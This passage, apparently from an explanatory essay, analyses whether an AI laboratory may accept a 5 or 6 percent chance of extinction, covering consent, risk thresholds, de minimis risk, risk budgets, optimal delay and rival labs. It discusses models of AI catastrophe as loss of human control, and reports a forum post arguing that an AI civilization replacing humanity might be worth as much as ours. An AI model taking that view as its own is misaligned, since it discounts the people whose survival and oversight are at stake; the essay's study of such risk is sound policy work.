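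An obvious objection is that people impose small risks on others all the time. Anyone who makes toast runs a tiny risk of burning down a neighbour's flat, and every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive; otherwise the right has a threshold, and somebody has to say where it is. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a narrower right that protects people only against high risks. A 5 percent chance of death would surely count as high, since it is more than 300 times the average American's annual risk of death from motor vehicles. A 6 percent chance would count too, so both would violate the right.

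In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that strong enough reasons can override. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test. Most pedestrians also drive or ride in cars, so they impose roughly as much risk on others as they bear. Insurance pays injured people and the families of those who die. Even people who never travel by car depend on roads for food and ambulances.

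A machine that might kill everyone fits this pattern badly, starting with the exchange of risks. The director would die along with everyone else, but sharing a danger is different from exchanging risks. The passengers in the taxi don't owe the driver permission to jump the bridge just because he would drown too. Rival AI laboratories arguably expose one another to similar risks, but a farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable risk on any of them.

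The laboratory would have to compensate people in advance, since extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. If avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to an American, as Jones calculates, a 5 percent risk calls for at least 500,000 dollars a person and a 6 percent risk for at least 600,000. Even at a tenth of the lower figure, paying eight billion people would cost 400 trillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. The laboratory could instead promise people a share of the wealth that a working machine would create, but only survivors could collect it. Whether such a share can justify the risk is a separate question.

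The only reply that can succeed is that everyone shares the benefit. If the machine would cure most diseases and its owners gave everyone access to the cures, the risk could be to each person's advantage, at least when judged in advance. But Hansson's condition applies to every individual, so large gains for some people can't make up for an expected loss to others. Suppose, counting only years of life, that a woman with 50 years left would gain three more if the machine worked. Her break-even risk is 1 − 50/53, or 5.7 percent. At any higher risk, she would lose years in expectation, even if everyone else stood to gain centuries. The person with the least to gain therefore sets the threshold, which can be far below the one for humanity as a whole.

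Benefits also have to reach the people who bear the risk. The philosopher Simon Caney makes this point about climate change, where the affluent would get nearly all the benefits of running the risk while poor countries would suffer most of the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a general rule from his argument that if one course of action could plausibly lead to violations of rights and another avoids them, people must take the second, however unlikely the violations are. For AI, this rule would require refusing to proceed whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, 6 percent or any other plausible figure, provided that refusing doesn't put anyone's rights in similar danger.

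Bostrom's heart patient suggests the objection that people dying of diseases the machine might cure never agreed to its staying off. Defenders of rights can reply that failing to rescue someone is a lesser wrong than harming someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stephen John's argument that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to do good. A dying person may have a strong claim to help, but probably not to help that risks everybody else's life. This reply depends on a moral difference between killing and letting die, which a person who judges only by results will not accept.

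### Could eight billion people consent?

If people agreed to the risk, most of these difficulties would disappear. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, and Häggström considers whether AI companies could get something similar from the public, but finds that the medical rule can't be applied in the same way. If every person had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call it informed consent if a project could go ahead over some people's objections, because those people would have no right to opt out.

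Häggström asks instead for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters know enough to judge it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He thinks such consent is necessary whatever the chance of extinction, because even if nobody dies, successful AI would upend the labour market and transform the rest of society.

A vote would still expose the losing side to a danger they had rejected. People in other countries would have no say unless those countries voted too, and people not yet born could never have one. Democracies impose risks on dissenting minorities, for instance when they build power stations or go to war, but the minority can usually campaign to reverse such decisions later. Nobody can reverse extinction, so an ordinary majority seems too little to justify a 5 percent chance of it, and unanimity would be impossible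 to get. Häggström's proposal would make the decision more legitimate than if a company made it alone, but it doesn't fully meet the objection that people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives.

If people haven't consented, imposing a 5 percent chance of catastrophe on them is wrong for the same reason as imposing a 6 percent chance, though perhaps not to the same degree. If a man secretly plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour with one bullet in a 20-chamber revolver, he imposes a 5 percent chance of death and violates the neighbour's rights. With a 17-chamber revolver, the chance is about 6 percent. This seems slightly worse, but the neighbour's complaint is the same. On Hansson's view the difference can matter more, because a larger risk needs a larger benefit to override the neighbour's right.

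Once people have consented to a risk, its exact size matters. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 5 percent risk of death hasn't agreed to one with a 6 percent risk, and a surgeon who learns of the higher figure before operating has to tell her. Similarly, if the public had voted to switch the machine on at a 5 percent risk and the director's safety team then corrected the figure to 6, she would have to ask the voters again.

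## If nearby chances are treated alike, where does refusal end?

If the director says she refuses at both 5 and 6 percent because the two figures are too close to treat differently, a critic can ask about 4 percent, which is just as close to 5, and then about 3. If each step instead cuts the chance by a sixth, as the step from 6 to 5 does, then 99 steps down from 6 percent the director is refusing a chance of less than one in a billion. That is thousands of times smaller than the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb.

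The same reasoning applies to increasing risks. If she would switch on a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, she must also switch on one whose chance is a fifth larger, and after 113 such steps she must switch on one with an 89 percent chance. The principle that forbids almost harmless machines therefore also permits one that is very likely to kill everyone.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. If taking away one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Each step looks harmless but the conclusion is absurd, so some premise must be false. Here the false premise is that two chances must get the same verdict if they are close together. The verdict depends on which side of the threshold each chance falls. With a threshold of 1 percent, only one of the 99 steps down from 6 percent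 changes the verdict.

So the objection defeats a careless defence of the near-pair claim, but not the claim itself. The critic can still ask which step changes the verdict, and why that one.

### What is special about one step?

One answer is that the harm of extinction and the benefit of success determine exactly where refusal ends. If success is worth B and extinction is 99 times as bad as success is good, proceeding is worth +0.1B at a 0.9 percent chance of extinction and −0.1B at 1.1 percent. The verdict changes between those two chances, but the value of proceeding hardly does, so a director who gets the verdict wrong this close to the line loses little. This removes most of the mystery about how a tiny difference in probability can matter so much, because by this measure it matters little.

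Few people know L and B well enough to get an exact line, though. Someone who can say only that extinction is between 49 and 999 times as bad as success is good has a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 2 percent. We might naturally call such a boundary vague. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, attribute a similar view to Martin Peterson, who thinks that no exact number separates risks small enough to ignore from the rest, but that people can often tell which side a risk is on. Pruss (2017), in *Natural Law decision theory*, gives two clear cases for chances of a benefit. An hour in an uncomfortable chair may not be worth a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of any finite length of bliss, but it is worth a 45 percent chance of 1,000 years of it.

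If the boundary for refusal is vague but lies between 0.1 and 2 percent, chances of 5 and 6 percent both clearly call for refusal, and nobody has to identify the smallest chance that does. But vagueness doesn't always support the claim that nearby chances should be treated alike. If someone thinks extinction is between 10 and 30 times as bad as success is good, their boundary runs from about 3 to 9 percent. Both 5 and 6 percent fall within that range, so it's unclear whether either calls for refusal.

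An authority can also choose a number. A speed limit has to be some number if the police are to enforce it, even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly 70 miles an hour. The exact number needs no deep justification, but it has to be roughly right, and somebody has to keep to it when a project's risk is slightly above it.

The remaining answer is that no sharp line separates acceptable chances from unacceptable ones. On this view, proceeding at 6 percent is a little worse than at 5, which is a little worse than at 4, and the wrongness fades gradually as the chance falls. The British ALARP scheme already works this way between its two limits. This approach suits decisions that are also matters of degree, such as how much a laboratory should spend on safety or how heavily a court should fine it. But the director must either turn the switch on or leave it off, and so still needs to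 know how much wrongness is too much.

These answers can be combined. Weighing costs and benefits shows roughly where the threshold lies. We don't know those costs and benefits exactly, so the threshold is vague, and a regulator can pick a convenient number within the vague range.

### Judging one step at a time

A person who asks only whether the next step matters can end up much worse off than when he started. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week it seems sensible to take the money. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to go back to zero.

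The man's preferences aren't transitive. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) explains that he may prefer setting 51 to setting 4, for the money, and 103 to 51, without preferring 103 to 4. Quinn thought this predicament was common, since eating a great many bites of food makes people fat even though no single bite does.

Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. But when the man gets there, he would still rather go up one more setting for another $10,000, and on the usual theory of rational choice he should take what he prefers. Part of *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) is therefore about when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. One plausible condition is that something has changed since the person formed it. Merely reaching the stopping point doesn't count as a change, because he knew when he made the plan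 that he would want to go on.

A laboratory that compares each new model only with the one before can also come to accept a large risk through small increases. Suppose its first model carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and each later model carries 1.1 times the chance of the one before. No model looks much worse than the last, but the 44th carries a 6 percent chance. A limit below 6 percent, set before the first release, would have ruled out the 44th model.

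One important difference is that the man may feel nothing extra at any single step, while every rise in the chance of extinction adds expected deaths. Going from 0.1 to 0.11 percent adds 800,000. A laboratory goes wrong if it treats each small increase as zero. If it instead weighed the added expected deaths against the benefits of each release, it would have a reason to stop in time.

### May anyone ignore a tiny chance?

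People do round small chances down to nothing all the time. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes noticing while cooking that an ingredient is missing and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He might consider the time it takes and whether the shops are open, but not the chance of killing somebody on the way. He treats that as a de minimis risk, one so improbable that a person may ignore it. (The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.)

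Expected value doesn't allow this, because it weights every outcome by its probability. The best-known problem that follows is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stake can be made large enough to outweigh any improbability. In Smith's version, a stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse he will order a nuclear strike that will kill billions. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, keeping the wallet means several expected deaths, so by expected value you should hand it over. If you lower the chance to one in a hundred billion, the stake can grow to include the suffering of survivors and all the people who would never be born.

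Smith proposes listing the possible outcomes of an action, removing those with a probability below some cutoff, scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculating expected value as usual. This removes the stranger's nuclear war from the calculation, so you keep your wallet. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the same idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* quotes his further argument that a person lives only once and so has good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make that life go badly.

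Proposed cutoffs for ignoring small chances vary widely, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but he thinks people may set their own cutoffs within reason.

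A 1 percent chance of catastrophe is 100 times Buffon's cutoff and 20 trillion times Monton's, so nobody can dismiss it as Pascalian. It is an ordinary probability, a little less than the chance that two people in a random group of four share a birthday. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next 100 years and a 1 in 6 chance from all sources together. Kosonen cites these estimates and says they are above any reasonable cutoff.

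Another difference is that the mugger can make up for any loss of credibility by raising the stake. For someone who objects to a 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive, the stake is fixed at eight billion lives, so if the chance turns out to be a million times smaller, expected deaths fall from 80 million to 80. The objector can raise the stake only by counting vast numbers of future people. The comparison with Pascal then has some force, since the chance that the future will hold septillions of people may really be tiny, as may the chance that one donor or researcher makes the difference between survival and extinction. Neither point applies to the director, who controls the switch and can make her case by counting only people now alive. The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* complains that people have begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines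 a low probability with huge stakes.

### Objections to ignoring them

A cutoff for ignoring risks is harder to defend than a break-even probability, although both divide a continuous range of probabilities. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and extinction is ten million times as bad as a project is good. Just above the cutoff, the expected loss is ten times the benefit, yet just below it the loss is ignored entirely. Peterson asked why someone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is 0.001 percent larger. Making the boundary vague only partly answers him, because a huge expected loss must still drop out of the calculation somewhere within the vague region.

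Lundgren and Stefánsson raise two further objections. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. If the risk is below the cutoff, a committee that ignores such risks must rate the paints as equally good, though one is plainly better. By the same logic, it could leave out a safety measure that cost nothing. Smith's version softens this a little, since it allows people to ignore a de minimis risk but doesn't require them to. But it would still allow the committee to pick the worse paint for no reason.

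The other objection is about whose risk to count. Suppose a chemical has a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody in any given town, and each town regards this as negligible. If 100,000 towns use it, it will kill about ten people, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than one in 20,000. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that applying the principle locally can mean ignoring a sure death. Applying it to the whole population, for as long as the chemical is in use and alongside every other chemical that regulators may allow, would avoid this, but no regulator could do the analysis. The principle was supposed to save regulators effort, so this is a serious problem for it. Its defenders Aven and Seif answer that it remains a useful perspective for handling risk in practice, according to Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

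A similar failure happens when many people could each help a little. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an asteroid that would end all life on Earth and a billion possible missiles, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. The chance of success is 63 percent if everybody fires, but nobody will fire if everybody ignores chances below one in 100 million.

### A risk cut into 5,000 pieces

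Ignoring small probabilities can make a risk of any size disappear if the risk is divided finely enough. Suppose the machine's 5 percent chance of killing everyone consists of 5,000 routes to extinction, each with a probability of 0.001 percent, and at most one of them can happen. Each route's probability is a tenth of Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000. Someone who applies the cutoff to each route separately would ignore them all and put the total risk at zero. They would also put a 6 percent risk at zero if it consisted of 6,000 such routes.

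Smith gives the example of a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If his cutoff is one in 15,000, he must take the risk of asbestos seriously, but he may ignore the risk of each kind, because each has a chance of only one in 20,000. Kosonen applies the same point to human extinction. The chance that a pandemic ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour. She says it "would be mad" to ignore a high total risk for that reason.

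One obvious fix, proposed in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to add up the probabilities of similar outcomes before applying the cutoff. All 5,000 routes end in human extinction, so they count as one outcome with a probability of 5 percent, which is high enough to stay in the calculation. This is surely right for the director's machine. It is less clear as a general rule, because extinction a day later is slightly better than extinction today, and somebody has to decide which differences are small enough to overlook. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery in which every outcome is below the cutoff, so ignoring them all leaves nothing. If people may instead ignore outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cutoff, they need to know whether to start with the worst outcomes, the best or those in the middle.

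Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the usual way of ignoring small probabilities "fatally flawed" for such reasons and describe a better one, tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, then ignores the worst ones, up to a small total probability, and likewise the best ones, except to break ties. However finely anyone divides the machine's risk, the worst outcomes still add up to 5 percent, so a cutoff of one in 10,000 can't remove them.

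Tail discounting has its own problems. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that a trader can get people who ignore small probabilities to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either still recommends some absurd long shots or leads to circular preferences.

Beckstead and Thomas trace the trouble to a deeper problem with the same structure as the sorites about 5 and 6 percent. On your deathbed you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹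 of working, and you die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call taking every trade reckless. To avoid it, you must either turn down some trade however much larger its prize is, which they call timid, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. They find all three positions hard to accept, and the scale of probability has no natural break at which to stop trading.

Smith's preferred solution is to stop measuring risk by probability alone. On his account, an outcome is a small risk if something would have to go abnormally wrong for it to happen. Killing someone on a short drive requires failing brakes or a pedestrian who runs into the road. Drawing the one marked ticket that condemns an innocent person to death requires nothing unusual, since some ticket has to come out. He would therefore never ignore the death lottery, however many blank tickets were in the barrel. His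 account handles splitting well, because blue asbestos and brown asbestos together are no more normal than either alone. But by the same reasoning, 5,000 abnormal routes to extinction still count as a small risk, however probable they are as a group. Hirvelä and Paterson object that risks "add up". Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory can meet this criticism to some extent.

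Rethink Priorities offers a more modest defence, which seems the most useful. Evidence is rarely good enough to distinguish a one in a trillion chance from a one in a quadrillion chance, so when a very low figure reflects only someone's uncertainty about how the world works, people may sometimes treat it as zero. This defence applies to the mugger but not to the asteroid, where everyone knows how the missiles work and what chance each has. It also doesn't apply to 5,000 routes to extinction if the evidence for their total probability is better than the evidence for the probability of any one of them.

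### Twenty projects at 5 percent

Splitting makes one large risk look like many small ones. The reverse happens when a regulator approves projects separately and their small risks add up to a large one, as in Häggström's warning about one AI release after another. If twenty independent projects each carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 6 percent each, it is about 29 percent.

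| Independent projects | Chance of no catastrophe at 5% each | Chance of no catastrophe at 6% each | Limit for each project if the total may not exceed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 73% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 54% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 36% | 29% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 8% | 5% | 0.10% |

A shared risk budget keeps the total risk fixed regardless of the number of projects. Someone sets the total and then divides it, as British regulators did with Concorde's permitted accident rate. The last column divides a total of 5 percent equally among the projects. With twenty projects, each may carry about a quarter of a percent. A project at 5 percent would use up the whole budget, and one at 6 percent would exceed it.

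The figures assume the projects fail independently. If all twenty used the same faulty safety method, they might all succeed or all fail, and the total risk would be closer to 5 percent than to 64. A sensible budget would allow for this, but also for projects that make one another more dangerous, for instance by racing.

Expected value alone doesn't always favour a budget. Suppose each success makes the world a seventeenth better and each failure ends it, so that the break-even probability is again about 5.6 percent. If the chance of failure were 5 percent, a director who goes by expected value would take the gamble twenty times, because doing so raises the expected value of the world by 12 percent. She would do this even though humanity would probably be extinct by the end. She would also take it a thousand times, like the person who accepts all the devil's trades. At 6 percent she would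 not take it even once. Most people would want a limit on the total risk. To defend one, they need either an aversion to risk or a moral objection to imposing it, and expected value includes neither.

A budget is easier to justify when projects duplicate one another. If five laboratories each build a machine that cures the same diseases, the world bears five risks for little more than one benefit. A separate limit for each laboratory does not account for this duplication.

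The risk budget has to count the risks that humanity has already survived. After nineteen successful launches, the earlier dangers are over, and the twentieth launch carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, just as the first did. But that is just as true before any other launch, so a regulator who ignores past risks for this reason will never find a reason to stop. The budget has to serve the same purpose as the stopping point for Quinn's self-torturer, and it can do so only if the regulator sets it before the first launch and doesn't reset it after each success.

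## When does one percentage point change what should be done?

The director who refuses at both 5 and 6 percent is deciding whether the machine, as it stands, may go on now. She may also have to decide how much to spend on making the machine safer, how long to wait, and what to do about a rival. These choices depend on how much the risks differ, and one percentage point can be enough to settle them.

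### Making a forbidden machine safer

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk is 83 million expected deaths. Suppose an engineer offers the director a safeguard that would cut the machine's risk from 6 percent to 5. If the threshold is 1 percent, she is not allowed to switch the machine on with or without the safeguard. If she is certain that nobody will ever switch the machine on, the safeguard saves no lives and she shouldn't pay for it.

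Few laboratories can be certain that refusing permission will keep the machine from running. The director may retire, her board may overrule her, or somebody may steal the design. If there is a one in ten chance that the machine runs despite her refusal, the safeguard prevents 8.3 million expected deaths. Even at 100,000 dollars a life, a hundredth of the usual American figure, that is worth 830 billion dollars. So treating 5 and 6 percent alike may be sensible when someone asks for permission, but it is a bad way to decide how much to spend on safety.

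The safeguard may also be a step towards permission. Suppose the machine's risk has to fall by five percentage points to reach the threshold, and each safeguard removes one point. The first four safeguards wouldn't change the verdict, so a laboratory that paid only for safeguards that did would never buy the first one, because it would seem to do no good. Quinn's self-torturer reasons in a similar way when he keeps going because each step seems harmless.

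### The price of a year's delay

For a long time, people who worried about extinction from AI rarely considered slowing it down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes conversations in which they mostly dismissed or ignored the idea, although they thought it wrong to speed AI up. Delay is now central to the debate, and it is easy to estimate roughly how many lives would be lost because of it.

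Around 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a working machine would end all those deaths as soon as it started, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk adds 83 million expected deaths. On this count, waiting a year is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than 62/83 of a percentage point, or about 0.75 points.

If a year of repairs cuts the risk from 6 percent to 5 percent, waiting saves 21 million lives on balance. If it cuts the risk only to 5.5 percent, waiting loses about 20 million.

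The starting risk also matters if safety work removes a fixed share of it. Suppose a year's work removes 14 percent of the risk. That is 0.84 points if the risk starts at 6 percent, so the director should wait, but only 0.70 points if it starts at 5 percent, so she should go ahead. Correcting the estimate from 5 to 6 percent would therefore change what she should do, provided she is deciding only when to launch, not whether.

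The sum leaves a lot out. If the machine could prevent only half of all deaths, the bar would fall to just under 0.4 points. Slow medical trials matter less than one might expect, because starting them a year late still delays every cure by a year. The sum also counts only the people now alive as lost to extinction. If there will be 100 future people for each living person, and they would get the benefits whether we launch now or next year, the bar falls to below 0.01 points.

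The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that last step. It accepts that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would destroy the whole value of the future. But an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilization, and the post argues that there is no impartial reason to assume it would be worth less than ours. The loss would then fall mainly on people alive today, who, according to the post, would do better with faster AI if they put the risk of extinction below about 15 percent. A commenter objected that the post offers no evidence for its strong claim that an AI civilization would be worth as much as ours. Another problem is that the 15 percent figure refers to the level of risk, while the case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls. At a 14 percent risk, a year's delay that lowered the risk by two percentage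 points would save 166 million lives and lose 62 million.

Other dangers raise the bar for waiting, because a delay leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war and pandemics, which a working machine might prevent. In an older model of this trade-off, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, used estimates from people at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 points from AI. Spread evenly over the model's 85 years, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 a year. Adding this to 0.75 gives a bar of about 0.9, so waiting a year to remove a full point of risk would still be worthwhile, but only just.

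### One point a year

In an online debate about delay, some people who are worried about AI proposed almost exactly this bar, saying that developers should slow down only if each year of slowing removes more than one percentage point of extinction risk. A critic answered that anyone who followed this rule consistently would accept at least a 1 percent chance of extinction every year for the sake of faster progress, and would probably cause extinction within a century. The arithmetic is right, since a 1 percent risk each year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred years.

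One reply was that a person who wants as many living people as possible to reach age 1,000 would not keep gambling like that. Building advanced AI is a single large gamble, and once it is over, no similar trade between speed and survival should remain. This seems a good answer for AI, but it would not help someone who applied the same rule to every dangerous technology in turn.

Another participant thought the rule mattered less than it seemed to, because even someone who accepted it should probably favour waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability, and should spend heavily on safety in the meantime. This participant thought there was around a 7 percent chance that the world would do nearly as much as the rule justifies.

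Others wanted a much lower threshold. One suggested 0.1 points a year, arguing that people care more about their children having a future than about defeating old age. Another guessed that governments would set it no higher than 0.01 if they faced the choice directly.

Suppose a five-year pause would halve the risk, as one participant thought plausible. It would remove an average of 0.6 percentage points a year if the risk started at 6 percent, and 0.5 if it started at 5 percent. Neither is enough if a year's delay must remove 1 point, or even 0.75, to be justified, and both are easily enough if it must remove only 0.1. Someone deciding on this pause would learn far more from settling how much risk reduction justifies a year's delay than from finding out whether the starting risk is 5 or 6 percent.

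### How long to wait

A director who decides to wait also has to decide when to stop. Bostrom works this out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. After a successful launch, the rate is 1/1,400. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p, and safety work removes a fixed share g of it each year. The best delay in years is

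t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch and r = −ln(1 − g) is the continuous version of g. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of the resulting delays are as follows.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
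| 10% | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | none | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | none | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly.

Bostrom's table has no column for a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, but the values can be calculated from the formula. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay is 6.8 months when the initial risk is 5 percent and 9.9 months when it is 6 percent. If safety work removes 35 percent of the risk a year, the director should launch at once when the initial risk is 5 percent and wait about three months when it is 6 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than about 37 percent of the risk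 a year for an initial risk of 5 percent, or about 32 percent a year for an initial risk of 6 percent.

These requirements are much stricter than the simple sum's 15 and 12.5 percent, mainly because of the death rate. The formula assumes a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average remaining life, 40 years. But only about 0.75 percent of people die each year now, because most deaths among people alive today are decades away, and only the deaths during a short delay count against it. With today's death rate in the formula, waiting is worthwhile if safety work removes at least about 12 percent of the risk a year when the risk is 5 percent, or 10 percent when it is 6. These figures are slightly below the simple sum's because, in the formula, a successful launch doesn't end all deaths, and some of those who die waiting would have died in a failed launch. If safety work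 halves the risk every year, the best delay at 5 percent risk grows from 7 months to about 2.4 years. Bostrom's short delays are therefore too short even for someone who shares his values. The extra wait at 6 percent risk is about three months with either death rate.

His later models also account for discounting, quality of life and aversion to risk. For the same 5 percent risk that halves every year, discounting future years at 3 percent raises the best delay from 6.8 months to 7.5. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the best delay falls to zero. Adding a mild aversion to risk raises it again to 4.4 months. Discounting alone therefore changes the delay less than raising the risk from 5 to 6 percent, which adds about three months, but each of the other two adjustments changes it more.

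Bostrom also expects safety work to progress rapidly once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and even use it to help them. He expects diminishing returns after that. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

A government that imposes a delay may have to promise that the delay won't last too long. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling and also end the delay by a deadline, when nobody knows how much protection safety research provides. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, and the deadline represents the lead over a rival.

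In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger systems, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. Running the current system adds danger over time, and each step up to a stronger system adds danger however fast the laboratory takes it. Slowing down therefore helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time. In one case where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory runs each dangerous system for longer.

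The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. The regulator allows a delay of at most 12 months, so the maximum total is 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory has to halve the danger almost six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, and the research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive, reaching the ceiling takes more than 30 months and no policy can keep both promises.

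Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if the research is at least 69 percent as productive. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original schedule takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the rest go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Gan leaves the question open for productivity between 57 and 69 percent.

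This policy puts the pause at the start, whereas Bostrom would put it near the end. In Gan's scenario, an early pause is best because what researchers learn protects every later system. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early lessons also go out of date. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, a 12-month pause works best when it starts after about nine months, but it lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an immediate pause would. The disagreement is mostly about how much more researchers could learn from a finished system than from its predecessors, which nobody has measured.

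The initial chance of catastrophe matters little to these results. When Gan repeats the calculation with 25, 10 and 5 percent in place of 75, lowering the ceiling to match, the figures of 57 and 69 percent stay the same. If the regulator kept the ceiling fixed, raising the initial chance from 5 to 6 percent would add a little over three weeks to the minimum time. Gan presents the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates, and assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that regulators can measure the danger. But whatever the exact numbers, a regulator can't promise both safety and a short delay without some evidence of how well safety research works.

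### If a rival would build it anyway

Gan's model represents the rival only as a date, but real rivals make their own decisions, and developers often cite them as a reason to continue. The LessWrong post *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* says that whether a laboratory should continue despite a 10 percent risk of extinction depends on what would happen if it stopped.

Suppose the director's machine has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and a rival's machine has a 6 percent chance. If she abstains, the rival builds with probability q, and the total risk is 6q percent. If she builds and this stops the rival, the total risk is 5 percent. Building therefore lowers the total risk only if q is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent. If q is 70 percent, abstaining leaves a risk of 4.2 percent, and building would raise it to 5 percent.

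Her case for building depends entirely on the one-point difference between her machine's risk and the rival's. If her machine also had a 6 percent risk, building it could never lower the total risk. If the rival's risk were 10 percent, building would lower the total whenever q was above one half. Counting the benefits of success changes the required q slightly. For example, if extinction is 99 times as bad as success is good, it falls from 83 percent to 80 percent.

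Building also has to be likely enough to stop the rival. Suppose the rival is certain to build if she abstains, and has a one in four chance of building even if she goes first. If the two machines' risks are independent, the total risk if she builds is 6.4 percent, compared with 6 percent if she abstains. To lower the total risk by building, she would have to be more than 82 percent sure of stopping the rival. If both build, the total is 10.7 percent.

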